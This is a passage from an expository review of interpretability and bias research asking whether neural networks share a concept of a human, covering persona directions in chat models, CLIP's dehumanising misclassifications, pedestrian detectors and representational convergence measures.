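| Second | avatar, egregore, swarm, hive, synthesizer | teenager, amateur, fool, comedian, procrastinator |
| Third | idealist, survivor, blogger, evangelist, altruist | robot, mathematician, virus, examiner, void |

The first direction was very similar in all three models, and the default assistant lay almost at one end, next to the consultants and reviewers. Hermits and bards lay at the other end with the ghosts, although they are as human as tutors, so the direction doesn't separate humans from nonhumans. Lu and colleagues used the name Assistant Axis for a closely related direction, the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for the other roles.

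The second direction is a better candidate. All five roles at one end are human, and most at the other end are not, such as the egregore (a spirit that arises from a group's shared thoughts). Lu and colleagues interpret the direction as running from collective to individual beings, which fits the swarm and the hive. Nonhuman individuals, such as the whale, and human groups, such as a jury, would help to decide between the two readings. Qwen 3 32B has a similar second direction, but the one in Gemma 2 27B seems to run from informal roles such as bartender to systematic ones such as theorist.

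Moving a model away from the assistant end of the axis made it more likely to respond under another identity, but the kind of identity depended on the model. Qwen tended to produce human identities. When asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, it responded that it was born in São Paulo. Gemma tended to produce nonhuman characters, and Llama produced both about equally often. If the axis ran from AI to human, all three models should have tended toward human identities.

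Models without chat training provide further evidence against that reading. Lu and colleagues took the axis from two chat models and applied it to the versions without chat training as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end made the completions describe therapists and consultants more often and religious callings less often. The assistant end apparently represented a kind of helpful human first and became associated with being an AI later.

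Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for the parts that make up such characters. They examined sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-3-4B, a small chat model, as it answered emotional messages as the default assistant or as one of four characters: a janitor called Jamy, a teacher called Jane, a factory robot, and a dog called Poppy. They also had the model write stories that had their own characters. After discarding features that were rare, active everywhere or tied to the wording of the prompt, they kept 108 features at an early layer, 225 at a middle one and 196 at a late one.

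To compare each character with the assistant, the researchers calculated how often their features overlap relative to chance:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{P(\text{assistant and character})}{P(\text{assistant})\,P(\text{character})}$$

Each *P* is the proportion of features present, and a value of 1 means no more overlap than chance. For features that carry tone or subject matter, Jane scored 1.94 at the middle layer and 2.03 at the late one. The lowest scores were Poppy's at the middle layer (0.80) and the robot's at the late one (0.37). The assistant is therefore closest in manner to a human teacher. But the features that make other characters behave like the assistant, or describe themselves as an AI, were most active when the model played the robot.

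Some of these features stayed active whichever character the model played. One early feature, which introduces an artificial identity, was active in 47% to 98.9% of the answers for each of the four characters, including the two humans, Jane the teacher and Jamy the janitor. Another, which accompanies immersion in a character, was active in 4.3% of the assistant's answers, 45% of Jane's, and 97.5% to 100% of those from Jamy, the robot and Poppy the dog. By this measure, Jamy was closer to the robot and the dog than to Jane. The clearest division in the study is between characters the model speaks as and characters it writes about, because the features for the assistant's traits and identity are almost entirely absent when it writes about a character.

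Features active for Jamy and Jane but not for Poppy or the robot would be candidates for "human". But with only two characters on each side, such a feature could equally represent having a first name and a job. A much better test would use Lu and colleagues' 275 roles and hold roles such as hermit, robot and whale out of the training data.

### Impressions of personality

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's representation of personality with people's, whereas the role studies compare characters with one another. The human data come from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". Two traits count as related if characters who score high on one tend to score high on the other.

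For the model, Qwen 2.5-7B, the researchers generated responses to everyday situations by characters at opposite ends of a trait scale, such as a joyful character and a miserable one. The difference between the model's average activations for the two sets of responses gave a direction for the trait. They did this for 385 traits, then used representational similarity analysis to compare how the directions relate to each other with how the traits relate in the human ratings. The correlation over all 73,920 pairs of traits was 0.765, or 0.708 without pairs of near-synonyms.

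Two directions account for 59% of the variation among the model's traits. One runs from ignorant and vague to knowledgeable and precise, and the other from cold and cruel to warm and kind. Psychologists had already found these two axes, competence and warmth, in people's impressions of one another.

Warmth and competence describe what a mind is like. They are easy to confuse with experience and agency, which concern whether there is a mind at all. A cruel, stupid ogre has a mind despite scoring low on both warmth and competence, and a chatbot can sound warm and competent whether or not it feels anything. Geng and colleagues also left out scales for demographic and physical features and for animal archetypes, so the comparison was unlikely to reveal a division between human and nonhuman characters. The strong match is good evidence that Qwen has learned how people describe personalities, although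 the study didn't test whether the model uses these directions.

When applied to quotations from 256 other characters, the directions produced profiles that agreed moderately with people's ratings (a median correlation of 0.33 across all the traits). The failures came from characters whose speech doesn't match their personality. Denny Crane, a declining and absent-minded lawyer from a television series, came across as focused and precise because he speaks with confidence. The directions picked up how he presents himself, but viewers also took his actions into account.

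### Facts, opinions or self-presentation

A direction associated with minds could represent the model's estimate of which beings have minds, what people say about those beings, or how the model presents itself. The trait directions look most like representations of what people say, since they match the structure of people's ratings. The way researchers measured the Assistant Axis and the features of the assistant's characters nearly guarantees that these concern how the model presents itself, because the model was speaking as someone at the time.

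Kim and colleagues' directions are harder to interpret. Adding a direction taken from an AI's statements about itself raised the rating for natural things, such as mountains, from 2.26 to 6.99 without teaching the model anything new about them, which favours self-presentation as the explanation. But the consciousness direction also overlaps with the one for mind attribution (a cosine of about 0.26 in Llama), so adding it may push the model to affirm minds in general, and the model's view of itself may play no special part.

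Kim and colleagues suggest that the altered models have an AI-centred bias, because their ratings for chatbots and technology exceed the ratings people give by the most. The paper's averages don't support this very well. With the effect of safety training removed, the models rate natural things, such as the wind, 1.97 points higher than people do, compared with 1.82 for chatbots and 1.80 for technology.

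An experiment could separate the three readings by using an invented cave animal, the "glim", so that the model can't repeat opinions about it from its training data. In one version of a passage, the glim avoids places where it was hurt and seeks out plants that numb pain. In another, it drifts with the current and reacts to nothing. The passage would also state whether the local villagers believe that glims have feelings, and a separate instruction would tell the model to speak as its usual self or as a priest who believes that everything has a soul. The researcher would vary the glim's behavior, the villagers' belief and the model's role one at a time, and measure the direction at the last word of the passage, before the model writes a reply.

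| What changes | Estimate of which beings have minds | What people say | Self-presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glim's behaviour | direction moves | no change | no change |
| The villagers' belief | no change | direction moves | no change |
| The character the model plays | no change | no change | direction moves |

A real direction may well respond to more than one of these, in which case the size of each change would be informative. The researcher should then increase the activation along the direction and ask the model whether the glim will return to the place where it was hurt, what the villagers will say about it, and whether the model itself has feelings. If only the last answer changes, the direction controls self-presentation, even if its discoverers named it something else.

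The passage should also have a version about a human stranger in the cave. Kim and colleagues built their mind-attribution direction from questions about chatbots, technology, natural things and animals, so a human would not necessarily score high on it.

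## Which people the learned category leaves out

The fourth requirement for a shared concept is a boundary that matches ours, and the easiest way to test it is with beings that everyone agrees are human. A network that leaves some of them out has the wrong boundary, however it classifies embryos or chatbots. In the best-known failure, in 2015, Google's photo app labelled pictures of Jacky Alciné and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues still considered the problem unsolved in *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023).

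### Portraits and ape labels

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, tested the model for the same kind of error. CLIP can sort pictures into any categories a user types in. It picks the label whose text-network output has the highest cosine similarity to the image network's output for the picture.

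The researchers gave CLIP 10,000 portraits from FairFace, a collection designed to balance race, gender and age, and 21 labels to choose from. Fourteen labels combined one of seven races with "man" or "woman". Three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"), and four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"). CLIP chose a non-human label for 4.9% of the portraits.

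| Group in FairFace | Non-human label | Crime label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Black people received a non-human label almost twice as often as the group with the next-highest rate. The rate was also 14% for people aged 20 or under, higher than for any other age group. Humans are biologically animals, so only the three ape labels are clear mistakes about species, but the paper doesn't give separate rates for those labels and for "animal".

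Radford and colleagues then added the label "child". The fourteen existing human labels all described men and women, so none fitted a five-year-old. With the new label, the share of children aged 3 to 9 given either a crime label or a non-human one (the published figures by age combine the two) fell from 35.0% to 4.3%. For those aged 10 to 19 it fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, and for people in their thirties it hardly changed (13.9% to 13.4%).

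Adding a label does not affect the image network, so CLIP's representation of each child's portrait was the same in both runs. That representation already contained enough information to favour "child" over "gorilla" or "thief". Once they had a suitable label, young children became much less likely than adults to get a bad one, which suggests that better labels might help adults too. But the paper gives no figures by race for the second run, so it isn't clear how much the new label narrowed the gap between Black people and everyone else.

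Every picture in the test showed a human, so the test could detect people whom CLIP misclassified as non-human, but not apes or dolls that it misclassified as human. A program that answered "child" to every picture would never have classified a person as non-human.

### Later versions of the test

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues replaced the fourteen labels for race and gender with a single one, "human being", and kept the seven bad ones. They used pictures of 597 paid volunteers, all with a neutral expression and the same grey T-shirt. OpenAI's CLIP classified only 13.4% of them as "human being". For two models with the same design, trained on public collections of captioned pictures, the figure was 18.6% with 400 million training pictures and 9.4% with 2 billion.

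CLIP may still have represented the volunteers as human despite these very poor results. OpenAI's model mostly assigned them the label "suspicious person", and the model trained on 2 billion pictures assigned "criminal" and "suspicious person", all of which describe humans. People also rarely caption a portrait "a photo of a human being", so that label may fit most portraits poorly. Birhane and colleagues call the crime labels dehumanising and connect them with a long history of treating Black people as less than human. That describes the harm fairly and is relevant to the moral sense of "person", but a network can make this error while still representing everyone as a member of the human species.

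The racial differences are harder to attribute to the style of the photographs, because every volunteer posed in the same way. A blank stare against a plain background resembles a police photograph, which may have made the crime labels more likely for everyone. The model trained on 2 billion pictures labelled 77.4% of the Black men "criminal", compared with 14.0% for the model trained on 400 million.

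Ape labels seem to have become less common as training data has grown. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 models trained on the two public collections. The models trained on more data were less likely to label a person as an ape but more likely to label a person as a criminal. *DataComp* (2023), a project on choosing better training data for CLIP-style models, ran Radford and colleagues' test separately with the crime labels and the non-human labels. Its best models put at most 0.1% of any group in a non-human category, but still classed a significant proportion of people as criminals.

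Running the two sets of labels separately can't explain the low figure, because when CLIP has to pick one label, removing the crime labels can't reduce the number of non-human answers. The models and their training data differ from OpenAI's, so the comparison isn't exact, but a drop from 14.4% to 0.1% is too large to dismiss.

It is less clear whether the improvement extends to the multimodal chat models of 2025 and 2026, because all of these tests used CLIP-style models. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) adapts the labels for multilingual models of the same type, but makes them choose between, for example, "photo of a Black man criminal" and "photo of a Black man animal". Because the test offers no neutral label, it can show which insult a model associates more strongly with a group, but not how often the model would exclude someone from the human category.

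### The typical person

A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but people count both as birds. Similarly, a network could treat some people as more typical than others and still classify everyone as human. Several well-known studies of bias in AI are about typicality, although people sometimes cite them as if they were about which people a network classifies as human.

*Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, 2022) found that words for people were closer to words for men than to words for women in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. The embeddings came from more than 630 billion words of web text. The study compared 30 words for people, such as "person" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 for women. The words for people had an average cosine similarity 0.017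 higher with the words for men than with those for women. This is a medium-sized effect (0.465 standard deviations) because such averages don't vary much from word to word.

The difference remained when the researchers removed words like "he", which writers sometimes use for anyone, and when they used embeddings from biomedical texts. Words for men were also not significantly more frequent than words for women. The researchers found a similar pattern with 538 words for personality traits and 252 verbs for things people do.

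But the writers of this text do count women as people. The way they write about "people" is slightly closer to the way they write about "men" than to the way they write about "women", and a network that learned their concept perfectly would learn this skew along with the correct boundary. The study is therefore evidence about whom we think of as a typical person, and a network that shared the skew would match us more closely, though that is undesirable.

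*Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) tested whether CLIP treats some people as the default. For each photo, CLIP could assign either the plain label "a photo of a person" or a label that also specified a race, such as "a photo of a Black person". It assigned the plain label to 47.9% of White people, but to 5.0% or less of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian or Latino people. When the alternatives specified gender, it assigned the plain label to 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. When they specified an age range, it assigned the plain label to more than half of people in their thirties and fewer than 1% of children under 10.

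*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) found the same default for race in other pictures. CLIP matched between 33% and 54% of White faces in three collections more closely to "a photo of a person" than to "a photo of a white person". This tendency was much weaker for other groups in two of the collections.

CLIP excludes nobody in these experiments, since "a Black person" is also a person. People who write captions tend to mention what they find unusual, and a model trained to match pictures with captions will reproduce this tendency. The bias is worth correcting in search engines, for example, where a query for "person" should not return mostly White men.

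The label CLIP assigns to a face also depends on how well the other labels fit. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) blended photographs of Black men into photographs of White men in steps of 5%. The average match with the "Black" label changed, but the average match with "person" stayed nearly constant. So for these pictures, CLIP matched Black men's faces with "person" about as well as White men's. It assigns the plain label less often to Black faces than to White faces because a more specific label fits Black faces better, while adding "White" makes little difference for White faces. Wolfe and Caliskan's percentages are therefore a poor measure even of how typical of a person each face is.

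Defaults are more directly visible in image generators, because they have to give a person some appearance. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, gave Stable Diffusion 138 prompts for front-facing photographs of people of different genders and nationalities. When the prompt specified neither, the pictures most resembled those of light-skinned Western men. Ghosh and Caliskan measured resemblance partly with CLIP, whose own defaults may have affected the result, but they also examined the pictures by eye.

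A default is more worrying when it overrides information about a particular person. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers gave CLIP-guided image generators a picture of a Black person as a starting point. When the prompt mentioned a national identity, the generators could lighten the person's skin. The output still showed a human, but it no longer depicted that person accurately.

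### Pedestrians that detectors miss

A self-driving car that fails to recognize someone as a person could kill them. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that the miss rate, the proportion of pedestrians a detector fails to find, was 20.14% higher for children than for adults. All eight missed children significantly more often. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites research that found higher miss rates for pedestrians with darker skin.

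Children take up less of the picture than adults, and in *Bias Behind the Wheel* the pedestrians that every detector missed also tended to be small in the picture. A distant child may cover too few pixels for any network to recognise her, in which case a detector would also miss an adult who appeared the same size. Poor light could similarly make darker-skinned pedestrians harder to see, and the paper raises brightness as a possible factor.

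Comparing children and adults at the same image size would show how much of the gap arises because children take up fewer pixels. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* takes this approach with eight detection methods, examining how differences between groups vary with the height of the bounding box. If children were still harder to detect at the same size and in the same light, the cause would more likely be the detector, which may, for example, have learned the proportions of adults.

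Even then, the detector might have represented the child adequately but scored her just below its threshold for reporting a pedestrian. Lowering the threshold slightly would fix the error but cause more false alarms.

### Telling the explanations apart

When a system fails to treat someone as a typical human, or as a human at all, there are three possible explanations. The representation may not distinguish that person from non-humans. Alternatively, the representation may be sound but the label or threshold wrong. Or the network may have a skewed idea of the typical human but the right boundary. Here are three hypothetical networks, each with a direction for "human" on which it gives the following scores:

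| Problem | Man of 35 | Woman of 80 | Infant | Gorilla | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed typical example | 9 | 7 | 5 | −6 | 0 |
| Wrong threshold | 9 | 7 | 5 | −6 | 6 |
| Infant missing from the category | 9 | 7 | −6 | −5 | 0 |

The network with the skewed typical example classifies all three people as human. The one with the wrong threshold excludes the infant, but any threshold between −6 and 5 would fix that. In the last network, no threshold includes the infant and excludes the gorilla.

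To find out which of these a real network resembles, researchers would need the scores of many humans and many non-humans, including apes, dolls and statues. They could train a linear probe to separate the two without using one group of humans, such as infants, and then test it on that group. If the probe classifies the infants as human, the representation is sound and any error by the full system comes from its labels or threshold. If it classifies them as non-human, the researchers could add some infants to the training data and test the retrained probe on others. Success would show that the network's representation contains the information, but not along the direction that works for adults.

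Radford and colleagues made the same type of comparison for race, gender and age. On portraits of White people, CLIP identified race correctly 58.3% of the time when it chose among written labels, while a linear probe on its representations was right 93.4% of the time. So the representations contained information about race that the label method often missed. On portraits of everyone else, the two methods were almost equally accurate (91.3% with labels and 92.8% with the probe).

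The poor fit of labels for White people may also explain why, surprisingly, White people received crime labels more often than any other group in the portrait test. If "White man" matches a White man's face only weakly, "suspicious person" needs only a moderate match to score higher. This explanation fits Wolfe and Caliskan's finding that CLIP tends to leave race out when it labels White people.

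None of these studies fitted a probe to separate humans from non-humans. The experiment with the "child" label comes closest, because it held the representation fixed and changed only the labels. It is good evidence that the labels caused most of the errors about children. The cause of OpenAI's 14.4% error rate for Black people remains unknown. *DataComp*'s low error rates show that a model of this type can avoid the mistake with similar labels, but not whether the original model's errors came from its labels or its representations.

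Wolfe and Caliskan also measured CLIP's representations without using labels. They calculated the self-similarity of a group *G* of *n* pictures, which is the average cosine between the representations **v** of every two different pictures:

$$s(G) = \frac{1}{n^2 - n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i}\cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j)$$

Self-similarity was 0.692 for children aged 2 or under and 0.573 for people in their forties, so CLIP places infants closer to one another than it places adults. Whether infants fall inside the human category depends more on their position relative to everything else. Measuring the average cosine similarity between infants and adults, and between infants and dolls, would show whether CLIP groups infants with humans.

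### Embryos, coma patients and Neanderthals

These experiments used portraits and street scenes, so they provide no evidence about embryos, patients without consciousness, extinct human species or emulations of people. Coma patients should be the easiest of these to test, since almost everyone agrees that they are human. A researcher could take photographs of sleeping people, edit in a hospital bed and a breathing tube, and check whether the score for "human" stays the same.

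Pictures are less useful for Neanderthals and emulations. A Neanderthal's face is known only from reconstructions, which an artist can make look more or less like a modern human's. An emulation has no face unless someone designs one. Researchers would do better to give a language model written descriptions of them and probe its activations.

Researchers would also have to choose their labels carefully, because the choice mattered so much for children. A model asked to choose between "unborn child" and "tissue" might give a different answer from one asked to choose between "embryo" and "human being" for the same description. People who disagree about embryos also disagree about which of these words to use, so no set of labels is neutral. Researchers could test several sets and report how much the answer changes. If it changes a lot while the model's representation of the description stays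 the same, the labels determine where the boundary falls.

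## Whether different networks arrive at the same representation

When a test makes a network choose between labels, the result depends partly on the labels. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing which inputs two networks represent as similar. If separately trained networks placed statues, embryos and emulations in the same position relative to ordinary people, they would meet the third requirement for a shared concept, agreement between networks. There is good evidence that large networks form similar representations, but very little of it concerns people.

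### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. A photograph and a caption are like two shadows of the same event. If the hypothesis is right, a network trained on either photographs or captions will come to represent the events behind both.

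Huh and colleagues suggest three causes:

1. *More tasks.* Every task a network has to perform rules out some representations, so fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.
2. *Larger models.* A large network can represent more functions than a small one. If there is a best solution, two large networks are more likely to come close to it, and so to each other.
3. *A bias towards simple solutions.* Networks tend to fit their data in simple ways, and the tendency may grow with size. This would stop two large networks from fitting the same data in different, complicated ways.

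The first cause gives some reason to expect a shared category of people, since many tasks require distinguishing people from things. But hardly any require distinguishing "looks human" from "human by descent", which differ only on the statue and the embryo among our eight cases. More tasks of the usual kind would therefore rule out many representations but leave both of these possible.

The paper also works out what networks would converge on in a simplified world. In this world, each event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and a network learns by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. The best network of this type represents two observations *a* and *b* as similar to the degree that they occur together more often than chance would predict. Up to a constant, the similarity equals their pointwise mutual information:

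$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose nurses appear in 1% of moments and hospital beds in 2%. By chance, they would appear together in 0.02% of moments. If they actually appear together in 0.5%, the ratio is 25, and the PMI, the natural logarithm of that ratio, is about 3.2. Pictures and sentences correspond one-to-one with events in this world, so the PMI of two events is the same in both, and a network trained on pictures learns the same similarities as one trained on sentences.

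For example, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in small photographs, and separately by how language models represent their names. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colours.

Pictures and sentences fail to match in just the cases that would distinguish one concept of a human from another. A photograph of a museum attendant can look the same as one of her wax double, although their captions would differ. No photograph of an adult shows who their parents were. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that networks cannot converge if they receive fundamentally different information. Their example is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a picture. They suggest that networks trained on two kinds of data can agree only to the extent that the data share information. The hypothesis therefore doesn't predict that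 an image network and a language model will agree on everything about humans.

### Counting shared neighbours

To measure agreement, Huh and colleagues gave an image network a set of pictures and a language model their captions. For each item *i*, they listed the *k* other items that each network represents as most similar to it. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average proportion of the two lists that overlaps. With *n* items and neighbour lists *N*, it is:

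$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

This invented example has five items and *k* = 2. The image network groups items mostly by whether they have an upright human shape, while the language model groups them mostly by whether they are alive or built.

| Item | Neighbours among the pictures | Neighbours among the captions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | farmer, statue | farmer, dog | 0.5 |
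| Farmer | nurse, statue | nurse, dog | 0.5 |
| Statue | farmer, nurse | bridge, dog | 0 |
| Bridge | dog, statue | statue, dog | 1 |
| Dog | bridge, statue | farmer, bridge | 0.5 |

The overall score is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5, which is exactly what chance would give, because two neighbours picked at random from the other four items would match half the time on average. The average also does not show the most interesting disagreement, which is that only one network groups the statue with the people.

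The image-text experiment used 10 neighbours and 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, so the match expected by chance is only 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The more accurately a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours tended to match those of the image networks, and the relationship was roughly linear. In a separate test, more detailed captions also improved the match. CLIP's image networks, which had learned from captions, scored higher than others but lost some of this advantage after further training to classify ImageNet pictures.

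The highest score in the main comparison was about 0.16, which means that the two networks shared on average 1.6 of an item's 10 nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues point out that the maximum is 1 and leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain. The score is about 16 times the chance level, so the agreement is real, but it is too low to assume that the networks agree about any particular item.

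The paper also compared 78 image networks with one another, using 1,000 photographs of scenes from the Places-365 collection, and separately scored each network on 19 visual tasks. Networks that did well on more of the tasks had representations more similar to one another than those of the weaker networks were.

### Local neighbourhoods or global structure

Two networks might place the same items close together but differ in their overall arrangement, just as two maps of a country could show the same villages around every town but put the towns in different places. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of the whole arrangement, compares the similarities between all pairs of items, including unrelated ones.

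*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two faults in how researchers had used such measures. Large networks represent each item with many numbers, and when there are few items by comparison, even unrelated representations can get a substantial CKA score. Large networks also usually have more layers. Researchers tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so having more layers makes a high score more likely to occur by chance. Both faults can make larger networks look more similar than they are.

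To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, then repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers. Doing this many times gives a threshold *τ* that scores from shuffled captions exceed only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is:

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\,0\right)$$

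For example, if a CKA score of 0.50 has a threshold of 0.45, the corrected score is only 0.09. A neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 hardly changes, falling to 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of image networks and language models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. The distances between neighbours also differed across networks, even where the neighbours were the same. The researchers therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other. They present it as a refinement of the platonic hypothesis, since a shared overall arrangement would imply shared neighbours, but not the reverse.

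*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* reaches a different conclusion. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that the neighbour score and CKA differ in two ways at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore devised a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, they connected all 1,024 items with a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of 1,023 connecting links with the shortest total length. They then calculated the proportion of links that two networks share.

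A tree has to connect everything, so if a network represents people in one cluster and buildings in another, at least one link must run between the clusters, even if every person's nearest neighbours are people. After the same correction as in the earlier paper, the overlap between trees was significant for all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size. You and colleagues conclude that networks do converge at the global scale.

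They then compared distances as well. A shared neighbour or link counted for less if its length differed between the two networks, after adjusting for each network's overall scale. A strictness setting controlled the size of this reduction. For each setting, the table gives the weight of a link whose length differs by 10% and the average score.

| Strictness | Weight of a link that differs by 10% | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
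|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant (1) | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| Stricter (0.1) | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| Stricter still (0.01) | less than 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The paper acknowledges that some of this fall is inevitable, because a stricter setting reduces the weight of any mismatch. Two networks can't reasonably be expected to agree on every distance to within 1%. The better evidence is that scores rose less with model size as the researchers tightened the requirement. So the two papers agree that exact distances don't converge well, but disagree about whether anything beyond local neighbourhoods does.

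Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain much of the disagreement in *From Plato to Aristotle*. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the image-text pairs they studied, these links made up about 88% of those that two trees shared. The tree score is therefore mostly a neighbour score with *k* = 1, which also explains why the two measures correlate so closely (0.968) in You and colleagues' results. The trees shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues did not establish that the number of these shared links increases with model size.

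In the example of people and buildings, a single link might show how the two clusters connect. Two networks could share the other 1,022 links and score 99.9%, yet still disagree on that one. You et al. note that individual links in the tree need not be long.

The evidence against global convergence also has a weakness, since Shi and colleagues show that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, either the middle or the last, and prepared the activations as in the original study, the trend kept its direction after correction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

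The measures are compatible because they test for different amounts of agreement, so networks can pass one test and fail another. For instance, if an item's three neighbours lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 in one network and 1, 4 and 9 in another, the neighbours and their order are the same but the geometry is different. Together, the results support the claim that larger networks agree more about close neighbours.

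Close neighbours are more informative about a network's concept of a human than the whole arrangement is. Huh and colleagues chose the neighbour score partly because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That similarity is also of little use here, since almost any sensible concept of a human includes Gates and excludes the orange. Whether a network places a statue closer to a farmer or to a bridge is a better clue to which concept it has.

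### Agreement in a larger collection

Which items count as close depends on what else is in the collection. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a red sports car may be a lorry because there are no other cars. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million items to choose neighbours from, using DINOv2, an image network trained without captions, and the language model OpenLLaMA.

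With 10 neighbours, the score fell from 0.135 for the original 1,024 items to 0.008 for 15 million. With one neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Scores between two networks of the same kind, such as two image networks, remained stable as the collection grew. In the larger collections, image networks and language models could make different but reasonable matches. An image network might match a car with another in the same pose, while a language model matched the car's caption with one about the same make.

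When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that image networks and language models share broad categories but organise the items within each category differently. They also found that agreement no longer rose steadily with newer language models, as it had in the original study. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in scores to using a fixed number of neighbours, which spans a shorter distance as more items are added. Both accounts imply that the networks agree less about fine distinctions than about coarse ones.

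Two networks could still agree on a coarse category such as people when compared on a large collection of pictures. If 200,000 of a million pictures showed people, a portrait's 10,000 nearest neighbours could all be people in both networks, even if the networks ranked those pictures quite differently. But this would also happen if both networks had learned only to recognise things that look human.

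A larger collection also makes the score less useful for disputed cases such as statues. Among 15 million pictures, a statue's nearest neighbours would probably be other statues. Those neighbours could be exactly the same in two networks even if one represents statues as close to people and the other as close to buildings. To learn how a network places statues relative to people, a researcher would have to remove the other statues from the collection.

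### What an average score leaves out

An overall score says little about any one concept, because a small number of items can hardly affect it. Suppose a set of 1,000 items contains 10 disputed cases, such as an embryo, a statue and a description of an emulation. The score is an average of 1,000 terms, each between 0 and 1. If two networks agreed completely on the neighbours of those 10 items and then came to share none of them, the items' own terms would reduce the average by:

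$$\frac{10 \times (1 - 0)}{1{,}000} = 0.01$$

At a realistic level of agreement, the effect is much smaller. If the 10 disputed items had an average score of 0.16, like the rest, losing all their shared neighbours would lower the overall score from 0.16 to 0.1584. The disputed items can also appear in other items' lists of neighbours. With 10 neighbours per item, each network's lists have 10,000 places, and the 10 items would fill 100 of them if they appeared as often as average. Complete disagreement over those places could lower the score by about another 0.01. Changing the layer or how researchers prepare the activations could easily have a larger effect.

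Conversely, two networks could agree on all 10 disputed cases and still have a low overall score because they represent buildings and landscapes differently. A useful test would report the score for the disputed cases separately. It would use clear humans and clear non-humans as the possible neighbours for those cases, then check which group the neighbours came from. If both networks placed an embryo among newborns, or both placed it among plants and animals, they would agree on something relevant to the boundary between human and non-human.

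The collections in these studies were not designed to test whether networks share a concept of a human. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, a 2026 paper on what alignment scores measure, makes the general point that a network's representations depend on both the network and the data researchers give it, so ability alone is unlikely to explain the scores. The 1,024 Wikipedia items very probably include people, because so many Wikipedia articles are about them. But Huh and colleagues name only the source of the set and do not break it down by subject, and both Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues reused it. Places-365 consists of scenes such as rooms and streets, and its classes describe the scenes rather than any people who may appear in them.

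The score of 0.16 is not broken down by subject, so it is unclear how much of it comes from items about people. Agreement might be unusually high for portraits, since faces are distinctive and their captions are often worded similarly. It might also be unusually low, because a caption may give a politician's party and career while the photograph shows only a man in a suit. A researcher could find out by sorting the existing 1,024 items by hand, which would take a day or two.

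### Matching units and translating between networks

Comparing single neurons is a more direct way to find out whether two networks share a particular category. A researcher can run the same inputs through both networks and look for pairs of neurons whose activations rise and fall together. Dravid and colleagues found such matches across a range of image networks and called them "Rosetta Neurons". Huh and colleagues describe these neurons as a common dictionary that the networks discovered independently, and Koepke and colleagues add that the matches extend across networks with different designs, tasks and training data. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar search on copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting points and found counterparts for only a few per cent of neurons.

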